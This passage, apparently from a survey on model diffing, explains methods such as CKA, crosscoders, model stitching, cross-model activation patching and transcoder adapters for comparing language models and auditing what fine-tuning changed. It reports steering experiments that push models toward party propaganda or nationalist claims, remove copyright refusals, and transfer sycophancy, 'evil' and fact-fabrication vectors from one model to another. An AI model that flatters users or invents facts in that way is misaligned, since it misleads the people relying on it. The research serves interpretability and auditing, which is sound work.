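Two models' activation vectors can have the same length and still not be directly comparable. Suppose two layers have two neurons each. The first represents cake as (1, 0) and law as (0, 1), and the second does the reverse. Both layers represent the two concepts equally well, but on a text about cake, subtracting the first layer's activations from the second's gives (−1, 1). The result would be the same if both layers used the first layer's encoding and the second represented law instead of cake. Separately trained models start from different random weights, so there is no reason to expect them to represent a concept in the same direction.

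### Lining up the tokens

Jiralerspong and Bricken pair up activations by comparing the text that the tokens spell.

1. Skip whitespace and special markers, then compare the next token in each model. If both spell the same text, pair their activations.
2. If they don't, add the next token on the side with the shorter text and compare again. Repeat until the two windows of tokens spell the same text.
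3. Pair the activations at the last token of each window, discard the others in the window, and continue from there.

If one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the first comparison is between "1989" and "198". Because "198" is shorter, its window grows to include "9", and the two texts match. The activation at "1989" is then paired with the one at "9". Both models have read the whole number by then, and Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that the last activation represents all of it. The activation at "9" may also contain information about that single digit, which a crosscoder could mistake for a difference between the models.

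This *window expansion* worked on 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts for one pair of models and 99.1% for another. Most failures were in chats containing curly quotation marks, emoji or other unusual characters. When the algorithm finds no match, it drops the rest of the text, so a behaviour that appears mainly in such chats would be slightly underrepresented.

### Likelihood per byte

Window expansion doesn't make token probabilities comparable. Suppose model 1 gives the token "1989" a probability of 0.01, while model 2 gives "198" a probability of 0.05 and then "9" a probability of 0.2. Both models give the year the same probability, since 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. But the average negative log-likelihood per token is 6.64 bits for model 1 and 3.32 bits for model 2, so model 2 looks better only because it splits the year into two tokens.

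The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $B$ is the number of bytes. "1989" takes up four bytes under any tokenizer, so both models score 1.66. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an unaccented English letter takes one, so it can be misleading to compare scores for different languages, but two models can always be compared on the same text.

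The formula slightly underestimates a text's probability because it counts only the tokenizer's standard way of splitting the text. For example, Model 2 might also have been able to write the year as the two tokens "19" and "89".

The same calculation works for any stretch of text that starts and ends at a token boundary in both models, such as the windows described above. A tool like LMdiff could therefore colour a text word by word for models with different tokenizers. It couldn't compare ranks, because the two models rank tokens from different vocabularies.

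### Linear CKA

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) gives a single similarity score for two layers without matching their neurons. Run both models on the same $n$ texts and take one activation per text from each. Put the first model's activations in the rows of a table $X$ and the second model's in the rows of $Y$, and subtract each column's average. The linear version of CKA is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

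where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Another way to calculate it is to make a table for each model of the dot products between every pair of texts, and take the cosine similarity of the two tables. CKA is therefore high when both models treat the same texts as similar to each other. The tables have one row per text, so the layers can have different widths.

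In the example with cake and law, suppose four texts have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the first model, and the two entries are swapped in the second. The two activations for each text are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, but the CKA is 8/(√8 × √8) = 1. Rotating or reflecting a whole layer, or multiplying it by a constant, doesn't change CKA. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses both measures for this reason. If training had only rotated a layer, the cosine similarity could be low but CKA would stay near 1. CKA also ignores signs. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that CKA equals the squared correlation when each layer has a single neuron, so two neurons with exactly opposite activations score 1.

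*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) lists several known failures of CKA. CKA can change when a model's function doesn't. If one of the two models above stored law at ten times the scale and its next layer divided it by ten, the model would behave exactly as before, but the CKA would fall from 1 to 0.71. CKA can also be high when much of what two layers represent is different. If two layers share one direction with a variance of 9, and each has a second direction with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other layer, their CKA is 0.99, although they share only one of their two directions.

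CKA scores can also be misleadingly high when there are few texts compared with the number of neurons. Two sets of random, unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries would score about 0.95 on 200 texts and 0.04 on 100,000. An unbiased version of CKA corrects for this. The choice of texts can also raise scores. If half are in French and half are computer code, almost any two models will separate the two groups, which raises their score.

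Usama and Chang used linear CKA to compare 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They took the activations at the last token of each problem and averaged the CKA scores over all 91 pairs of models.

| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before a simple classifier can predict whether the answer will be correct | 0.875 |
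| Layers after that point | 0.274 |
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |
| The same models with random weights | 0.864 |

They conclude that models read problems in similar ways but work out answers differently. The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed, except in maths, where they were more alike on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76).

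The last row is the most useful for interpreting CKA in general. Untrained models scored higher than the trained models' 0.61, so that score doesn't by itself show that training led different models to similar representations. Some of this may be due to the small sample, since random vectors of typical width would score about 0.84 on 800 texts. Usama and Chang say they reduced this problem by subtracting averages, but the standard formula already does this. Their other safeguard, a separate measure based on which texts are nearest neighbours, is more convincing. It also gave the untrained models a higher score (0.592 against 0.435).

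When two models have different numbers of layers, researchers must also choose which layers to compare. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) calculates CKA for every pair of layers and averages the results. This gives one number for the two models, but the average includes comparisons between the first layer of one and the last layer of the other.

CKA measures how similar two layers are but doesn't show which concepts they share, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out. This is its main drawback for an auditor, because a model could learn a dangerous behavior with almost no change in the score.

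### Model stitching

*Model stitching* learns a map that converts one model's activations into the other's. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found CKA scores above 0.5 for many pairs of chat models and takes this as a sign that a linear map could work between them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. Each map multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds an offset:

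$$T_\uparrow(h^A) = P_\uparrow h^A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h^B) = P_\downarrow h^B + b_\downarrow$$

Here $A$ is the smaller model and $B$ the larger one. Training adjusts both maps together to minimise

$$\|T_\uparrow(h^A) - h^B\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(h^B) - h^A\|^2 + \alpha\Big(\|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h^A)) - h^A\|^2 + \|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h^B)) - h^B\|^2\Big)$$

The first two terms make the converted activations accurate. The bracketed terms push the two maps to undo each other, so that an activation changes little when it is converted and then converted back.

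To test a map, Chen and colleagues ran a text through the first layers of one model, used the map to convert the activations, and predicted the next token with the other model's remaining layers. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per token in nats, so lower is better.

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
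| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original models' performance and say that the smaller model limits them. Their description fits the step from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, which did about as well as GPT-2 small alone, but every other combination did worse than either of its models. Going from the small Gemma to the large one raised the loss by 0.76 nats per token compared with the small model alone, so the typical token was less than half as probable. A linear map therefore loses a lot even between models from one family trained on the same data.

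A map can also translate a steering vector. Chen and colleagues multiply the vector by $P$ and leave out the offset $b$, because the vector represents a direction rather than a position. They tried this between the two Gemma models with vectors that change the language of the reply, and it worked well for some languages but poorly for others.

### Dedicated feature crosscoders

Stitching translates concepts that researchers have already found in one model. To search for unknown differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken returned to crosscoders. Because ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared latents, their *dedicated feature crosscoder* (DFC) reserves part of the dictionary for each model in advance. It divides the latents into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$, and minimises

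$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|h^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B\Big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term revives latents that have stopped being active, and BatchTopK limits how many are active at once. A latent in $I_A$ reads only model A's activations and helps reconstruct only those, so training does not push it to become a shared latent.

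The first test of the DFC used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. Each concept was a random direction. To imitate a difference in architecture, a random linear map with an offset turned the first model's directions into the second's. A latent counted as finding a concept if the cosine similarity between its direction and the concept's true direction was above 0.8.

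The DFC found more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that the DFC had assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because an auditor can check them but can't check a concept that is missing from the list. The test was easier than a real comparison in one respect, because a single linear map related all the shared concepts exactly, while the stitching results show that real models don't match this neatly.

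The real comparisons used 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. The dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model. The DFC reconstructed the activations as well as an ordinary crosscoder did, explaining 81.7% of the variance.

### The exclusivity score

Nobody knows the true list of exclusive concepts in a real model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore check each latent with a stitch, trained separately from the crosscoder, that translates the latent's direction into the other model. They then steer both models at a range of strengths on open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent whose effect is completely different in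 the other model gets a 5. They leave out latents that have no clear effect when used to steer the original model.

The DFC's reserved latents were scored alongside the 500 latents in an ordinary crosscoder that were most skewed toward each model. Scores of 5 were more common among the DFC's latents, and scores of 1 were more common among the ordinary crosscoder's. Shared latents scored about the same with both methods.

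This supports the DFC, but a high score for a single latent is weak evidence. The transfer can fail because the other model has no equivalent direction or because the stitch translates the direction badly. Stitches are trained to minimise average error, so a direction active at one token in ten thousand barely affects the map. Chen and colleagues' steering vectors sometimes failed to transfer even between two Gemma models.

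There may also be a problem with the translation. The formula in the DFC paper adds the offset $b$ to each direction, which Chen and colleagues leave out. This would add the same vector to every translated latent. The published examples hint at this effect, since translated latents for floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal time limits all made Qwen3-8B repeat phrases about "the user". But strong steering of any kind might cause this repetition, and steering with random directions would help test this. The judge gave the latent for legal time limits the highest similarity rating, because both models ended up talking about problems.

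### Party narratives, American exceptionalism and copyright

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta. They also compared GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model. More than 4,000 reserved latents in each model were active and had a clear description, so the researchers asked Claude to flag those that might matter for safety. It flagged 251 in Qwen and 351 in Llama. They then steered the models with the most promising ones.

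| Model and latent | Steering towards it | Steering away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives | The model defends the government's actions in 1989 | The model describes the Tiananmen Square protests and their suppression, which it normally refuses to discuss |
| Llama-3.1-8B: American exceptionalism | Balanced answers turn into claims of American superiority | No interpretable effect |
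| GPT-OSS-20B: copyright refusal | The model refuses to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | The model attempts to write out song lyrics, mostly inventing them |

Each of these latents had an exclusivity score of 5. Claude also rated the answers to 30 prompts at each steering strength. In Qwen, alignment with party narratives rose and fell with the steering strength, while the text stayed coherent. Steering Llama with the corresponding vector and steering Qwen towards American exceptionalism both had almost no effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, turning off copyright refusals also made the text much less coherent, so the evidence for that latent is less clear.

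To check that the Llama latent wasn't about national pride in general, they asked the model to describe China, India and Italy. When steered with the latent, the model described the United States each time. This required steering at 4 to 10 times the latent's highest normal activity, and some of the text was highly repetitive. The result is good evidence of what the latent represents, but it doesn't show how much the latent influences ordinary answers.

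The researchers were looking for political censorship because earlier work had found it in a DeepSeek model. They did not expect the copyright latent, so it is the better example of the method discovering something unknown.

Anthropic also found a latent for party narratives in the DeepSeek model and presents this as confirmation that the method finds similar behaviours across models. However, the DeepSeek model is built on a Qwen3-8B model, as its name indicates, so it may have inherited the behaviour from Qwen.

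Anthropic also reports that the latent for party narratives appeared in all five runs and the one for American exceptionalism in four. The runs used different settings, reserving 1%, 3% or 5% of the dictionary for each model. Narrower latents were less reliable, with those for Hong Kong and Taiwan each appearing in two runs. An ordinary crosscoder found a broad version of the party latent, but it ranked 1,898th by exclusivity, so an auditor would be unlikely to look at it.

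### Moving a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen

None of these comparisons would mean much if the crosscoder had matched the two models' shared concepts badly. To test the matching, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic and used the shared latents to translate it for Qwen. They had found this vector, $v^A$, without the crosscoder. They selected the set $S$ of the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it, and averaged the Qwen directions of the same latents:

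$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A)$$

They then rescaled the result to the length of the original vector. The rescaled vector produced the same kind of excessive agreement and flattery in Qwen as in Llama. Vectors for "evil" and for making up facts also transferred. With the vector for making up facts, both models invented plausible Nobel Prize winners.

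No single latent closely matched the sycophancy vector; the highest cosine similarity was 0.38, for a latent about emotional first-person language and narcissism. But if the ten directions were orthogonal, they would together account for about 62% of the vector's squared length. The transfer therefore tests whether many latents match at once, which is harder to attribute to chance than a single match.

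The evidence consists of sample answers. Translating vectors from ten randomly chosen shared latents would have been a useful control. The test shows that some concepts labelled as shared are in fact shared, but it covers only the shared part of the dictionary, so it doesn't make the labels in the reserved parts any more reliable.

### Absent, or only not found

Anthropic describes the latent for party narratives as absent from the American models. In the paper, Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for this concept with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. They state that this doesn't mean Llama hasn't learned the concept. The latent is most active on texts about human rights and political dissent in China, a subject Llama can clearly write about.

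Other latents in the reserved parts may not be exclusive to one model, despite the label. A random sample of those with an exclusivity score of 5 included hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years, dowries and the web framework Django for Qwen. Both models probably learned something about all of these subjects. Latents for hacking, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to get around safety rules appeared in the reserved parts of both models, and both refused such requests in similar ways.

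The DFC's design probably contributes to this. It reserves about 6,550 latents for each model, regardless of how many concepts are exclusive to that model. If only a few hundred are, training will use the remaining reserved latents for whatever reduces the error. A concept that both models share can then take up one reserved latent for each model, the same kind of split as latent decoupling in an ordinary crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that one model may have a single direction for something that the other spreads over several latents.

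The differences between runs are another reason for doubt. Of the three runs with 5% reserved, two found a latent for Hong Kong's political status in Qwen and one didn't. Qwen was the same model each time, so the crosscoder can miss a concept that a model has. When a latent has no counterpart in Llama, the crosscoder may have missed the counterpart.

A stronger test would search for the concept in Llama directly. A researcher could run Llama on answers that repeat party narratives and on neutral answers to the same questions, then steer it with the average difference in activations between the two sets. If Llama began to defend the government's position, it would have a usable direction for the concept, and the two models would differ in when they use it. If it did not, there would be stronger evidence that Llama lacks such a direction, though a different set of answers might still reveal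 one.

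## Moving activations from one model to the other to test causes

A latent that is active only in the fine-tuned model may not affect the model's output, because later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for confessing past faults that appears in a fine-tuned model but not in its base. Finding this latent doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses it, or that the base model lacks a direction that could make it confess. Steering can test such a direction, but often only at strengths the model never reaches without steering.

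Another test is to copy an activation that one model computed on a text into the other model as it processes the same text. If the second model then behaves more like the first, the activation accounts for at least part of the difference in their behavior.

### Cross-model activation patching

Ordinary *activation patching* uses one model and two inputs. As *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes it, the researcher stores the activations from an intact prompt, runs the model on a corrupted version, and puts back one stored activation to see how far the right answer recovers. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) instead ran two models on the same input and patched activations from one into the other, which they call *cross-model activation patching*.

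1. Run one model, the donor, on a text and store its activations.
2. Run the other model, the recipient, on the same text and record its output.
3. Run the recipient again, but replace the activation at a chosen place with the donor's. All later computation uses the replaced value.
4. Compare the new output with those of the two unaltered models.

If the text has two possible answers, A and B, the difference between their logits gives a convenient scale. *Test, then Route* (2026) uses the following measure for patching between prompts, and it works equally well between models:

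$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \text{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Here LD is the logit of A minus the logit of B. If LD is −1 in the recipient, 3 in the donor and 1 in the patched recipient, the patch has transferred half the difference in LD.

Replacing the whole activation at every position of a layer amounts to joining the donor's lower layers to the recipient's upper ones. This is model stitching, but it needs no learned map because both models started from the same weights. To locate a difference, researchers patch only some positions or components. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that even then, the result shows where information begins to affect the output, but the weights that fine-tuning changed may lie further upstream.

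### Entity tracking in Llama and its fine-tuned versions

Prakash and colleagues studied how models keep track of objects in boxes. A prompt lists seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". They compared the original Llama 7B with Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on conversations, and with Goat and FLoat, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. The arithmetic models were clearly better at the task, although it involves no arithmetic.

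To find the parts of Llama that do this, the researchers looked at *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one. They found 72 heads that together matched the full model's accuracy when every other head's output was fixed at its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with Llama's 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
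|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat 7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat 7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads had near-zero accuracy. The last column overstates how much the overlap explains of what fine-tuning added, because it also includes what Llama could already do. Goat gained 0.16 over Llama, and the shared heads account for only 0.07 of that. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that included roughly all of Llama's.

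The heads do the same jobs in all four models. Some detect and pass on the position of the right object in the list, and others, the *Value Fetcher* heads, use this position to look up the object. In one test, the researchers asked Llama about the first box in a list but replaced its position heads' activations with those from a prompt with a different list and a question about the third box. Llama then tended to name the third object in the original list.

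Patching then showed which step had improved. Replacing Llama's Value Fetcher outputs with those from Goat or FLoat made it perform as well as the fine-tuned model. Patching the heads that pass on the position also raised Llama's accuracy substantially. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism Llama already had.

The second patch is better evidence of where the improvement arose. Value Fetcher heads act last and carry the answer, so patching in their output would bring the donor's better answers into Llama even if all the improvement had happened earlier. The position heads act before them, so the second patch suggests that fine-tuning also improved the information the lookup relies on.

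The study covers only one task and three fine-tuned models, as noted in the paper. Llama also got two thirds of the questions right before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had a working mechanism to strengthen. The result is weaker evidence about behaviours that a base model never shows.

### Running base activations through the chat model

Minder and colleagues used patching to measure how much of a chat model's behaviour their crosscoder latents account for. They took the base version of Gemma 2 2B's activation at layer 13, added the chat directions of a set of latents $S$, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat version:

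$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then computed the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and those of the unmodified chat model on 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the answers. A set of latents that matters for chat behaviour should reduce the divergence.

With no latents added, the divergence was more than three times as high over tokens 2 to 10 of the response, the first nine measured, as over full responses. Base and chat models apparently differ most in how they begin an answer. Using all the crosscoder's latents cut the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over those nine tokens.

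To test whether the ranking of latents by relative length is meaningful, the researchers split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents most skewed towards the chat model into a top and bottom half. On the nine tokens, the top half cut the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. But the top half contains about 1,450 latents besides the 134 chat-only ones, so the test doesn't show how much of the 50% comes from the chat-only latents.

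The same ranking failed for the crosscoder with the L1 penalty, where the bottom half of the 3,176 chat-only latents did better on the nine tokens than the top half. Ranking them by Latent Scaling instead identified a half that came close to BatchTopK's result. This is independent evidence that the L1 penalty produces misleading lengths, because the test measures predictions and doesn't depend on how the latents look.

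### What the crosscoder leaves out

In the test with all latents, the researchers replaced the base model's entire reconstruction with the chat model's. Only the base model's reconstruction error remained:

$$h_{\text{all}} = \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}}, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$$

Using the chat model's error as well would have reproduced the real chat activation, with a divergence of zero. The 41% that remained over full responses therefore comes entirely from what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. That error is a small part of the activations, but it evidently has a large effect on behaviour.

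Minder and colleagues also tried the opposite combination, the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's error. Over full responses, this cut the divergence slightly more than the chat reconstruction had. Over the nine early tokens, it did more than twice as badly. Someone who read every latent in the dictionary would learn a lot about how the chat model begins an answer but might miss much of what shapes the rest.

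Two complementary parts can each remove more than half of the divergence because, for small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If either part alone moves the predictions halfway to the chat model's, a quarter of the divergence remains, which is a cut of 75%. For the same reason, a cut of 50% may mean that the predictions have moved only about 29% of the way.

### The tokens between the question and the answer

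Many of the chat-only latents respond mainly to the markers around each turn of a conversation. To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's full activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else. The divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the nine early tokens. These results were as good as or slightly better than those from using the top half of the latents. A few positions can have this much effect because attention heads in later layers read from them while the model generates its answer.

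Part of the improvement may come from fixing a problem that the hybrid creates. Base models often handle the markers poorly, so the base activations there may be especially poor input for the chat model's later layers. Replacing them would then reduce the divergence even if the activations at the markers carried little information about how to answer.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a similar pattern without relying on chat markers. The study asked models in a plain prompt whether a German text was by a human or an AI, and patched activations between base models and versions trained on example conversations. It measured how well the answers separated the two kinds of text using $d'$, which is zero at chance and negative when a model tends to get the order backwards. These are the results for Apertus 1.5 8B on textbook summaries, with patches at layer 16 of 32.

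| Patched positions | Base activations in the fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned activations in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| The text | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| The question and answer cue after the text | 0.41 | −0.42 |

Patching the activations for the text made almost no difference, while patching those after it transferred the whole change. Fine-tuning had apparently affected how the model used what it had read. But at layers up to 12, patching the text activations transferred part of the change in Apertus, though not in OLMo 2, the other model. By layer 16, the question's activations already contain information from the recipient's own version of the text, so patching the text there is too late. A position may therefore contribute to the change even if patching it at one layer has no effect.

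### Rebuilding a reasoning model by steering its base

If researchers understand what fine-tuning changed, they should be able to reproduce the change in the base model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tries this with models that write out long chains of reasoning, and calls the approach *constructive model diffing*.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 latents on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. The latents sorted sentences into types of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each type, they trained a steering vector to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagreed.

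The base model then solves problems while the reasoning model processes the same text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the autoencoder identifies the type of step from the reasoning model's activation, and the matching vector steers the base model. Otherwise, the base model continues without steering. The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed on three sets of maths problems.

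| Training of the reasoning model | Pairs of models | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | About 76% |
| Imitating another model's reasoning | 4 | About 11% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1 | About 20% |

If a base model solved 40% of the problems and its reasoning version 80%, closing 76% of the gap would mean solving about 70%. In the first row, steering affected only around 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while imitation adds new ones.

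The first half of this conclusion has stronger support. A few vectors can't contain the solutions, so much of the skill must have come from the base model. However, the reasoning model was used throughout to identify every place where it would have continued differently from the base model. The ability to identify where to intervene may be a large part of what makes a reasoning model good.

Low recovery is harder to interpret because imitation may have created new mechanisms, or it may have changed old ones in ways that a single vector at one layer can't reproduce. Recovery was close to zero for the two smallest imitation-trained models and reached 15–20% for those with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the size of the base model also seems to matter.

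### Adapters that learn the change in each layer

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, reproduce the fine-tuned model in more detail. Each layer contains attention heads and an *MLP*, a small network that processes every position separately. Hu and colleagues keep the base model's MLP and train a sparse correction $T$ to run beside it:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{ft}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x), \qquad T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

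$T$ has the form of a sparse autoencoder, but it outputs the change in the computation instead of a copy of the activation. Every latent in $T$ therefore represents a change made by fine-tuning, so we don't need to sort shared latents from exclusive ones. The rest of the network, including the attention heads, comes from the fine-tuned model.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning. With the base model's MLPs and no adapter, the network's top prediction differed from the fine-tuned model's at 28.5% of tokens, and the network barely reasoned at length. The best adapter reduced the difference to 9.2%. On test problems, networks with adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning and wrote answers about as long as the fine-tuned model's.

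A language model sorted a sample of the latents by the texts that activated them. It classified only 8.6% as reasoning, 37% as mathematics, science or code, and about 48% as ordinary language. Hu and colleagues take this as a rough sign that much of the training's effect was to add knowledge of the subject. But these percentages count every latent equally, and a small group of latents can have a large effect.

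One such group makes the model write "wait" and similar words before it reconsiders. It consists of 4,812 latents that promote these words and 811 that are active at fixed positions in the chat template, together 2.4% of the total. Removing both kinds lowered the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. Adding both kinds to the network without the other corrections raised it from near zero to 8.2, while adding only the word-promoting latents gave 1.5 and adding only the template latents gave 0.2. So the words depend on both kinds together, and the chat template is again involved.

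Without these latents, answers were less than half as long, but accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests. On the fourth, a set of competition problems, it fell from 26% to 20%. Hu and colleagues traced an example in which the model wrote "Wait" after reaching the correct answer, and they found no latents for checking the answer or expressing doubt. Much of the hesitation seems to be a writing habit that does little to improve the result.

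The latents that promote "wait" relied mostly on representations from the base model. That seems to conflict with Venhoff and colleagues, who found that imitation training, the kind used here, installs new mechanisms. Both findings can be true if fine-tuning adds new computations that use old representations. Prakash and colleagues' result is also a mix of old and new, with additional heads doing a job that existing heads already did. Whether fine-tuning "reuses existing mechanisms" therefore depends on whether "mechanism" means a representation, a component or a whole behaviour.

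### Activations that neither model would produce

Patching can create a combination of activation values that never occurs in either model. Suppose two entries of an activation are (1, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the fine-tuned model on the same text. A later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1.5)$, which is zero in both. Copying only the second entry into the base model gives (1, 1), and the neuron outputs 0.5. Any effect this output has on the answer comes from the patch, although it might look like a behaviour of the fine-tuned model.

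Laubrock's results appear to include examples of this. In the table above, the fine-tuned model's activations lowered the base model's score to −0.42, far below the fine-tuned model's own −0.04. Apertus with its first layer from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base scored 0.73, better than either original. Of 18 such combinations for Apertus, six scored reliably outside the range of the two originals.

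As a control, Laubrock combined the same models and had them judge whether factual statements are true, a task on which fine-tuning had changed little. None of the 14 Apertus combinations fell reliably outside the range, so joining layers evidently doesn't damage the model in general. But both original models were good at this task and close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. A fairer control would be another task with near-chance performance that fine-tuning had not changed, and Laubrock concedes that the study lacks one.

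Simple safeguards don't catch every such case. *Test, then Route* counts a changed answer only if the two possible answers together still have at least 30% of the probability, which excludes patches that reduce the output to nonsense. But an Apertus combination with eight fine-tuned layers kept 39% on the two answers and scored −0.50. Patching in both directions helps, because an accidental effect is less likely to appear as a loss in one direction and a matching gain in the other.

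Activations can also stay close to normal and still lead to worse predictions. Hu and colleagues trained their adapters partly on mixed networks, feeding activations from the fine-tuned model into the adapted layers and vice versa. Without this training, the adapters' activations remained numerically close to the fine-tuned model's, but the predictions of partly adapted networks became much worse. In another test, they tried to suppress the hesitation latents in the fine-tuned model itself by subtracting their contribution. Subtracting at full strength made the output incoherent, so they used half strength.

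## What comparing outputs alone finds and misses

Patching activations between two models requires the weights of both, which only the developer has for most commercial models. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical investigator with only a model's inputs and outputs as an outside regulator called in after an incident. Such an investigator can still collect answers from two models and look for systematic differences.

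### Reading answers side by side

*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for developers deciding whether a new model should replace the current one. A third language model compares the two answers to each prompt, gives a score between −1.5 and 1.5, and explains its choice. The tool groups these explanations by theme, shows average scores for each type of prompt, and lists phrases that are much more common in one model's answers. Within three months, over 400 people at Google had used it to analyse more than 1,000 comparisons.

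Kahng and colleagues watched six people use the tool. Three looked for faults they already knew about, one of whom searched for "I'm sorry", which often signals a refusal. Another participant read the lowest-scoring answers one by one because the rater is sometimes wrong. The rater's explanations cover only the reasons for its scores, so they may leave out differences that don't affect quality.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to propose how two models' answers differ. GPT-4o read pairs of answers in small batches and suggested scales such as "formal to friendly". Two other models then judged which answer in each pair was further along each scale. They judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict counted as a tie if it changed with the order. Dunlap and colleagues dropped scales on which the judges rarely agreed or the compared models barely differed.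 They then had GPT-4o look for new scales in the pairs whose answers the remaining scales didn't distinguish.

In real conversations, Llama 3 70B came across as friendlier, funnier and more controversial than GPT-4. Scores on traits like these predicted which model had written which answer with 80% accuracy.

VibeCheck also misses some differences that people notice. In an earlier study, 200 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and found ten characteristic differences. VibeCheck found most of them on the same data, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it takes questions literally. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o overlooked these faults because GPT models share them.

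### Two ways to turn answers into claims

Kempf and colleagues built an improved, four-step version of this approach that starts with one answer from each model to every prompt.

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each one more strongly.
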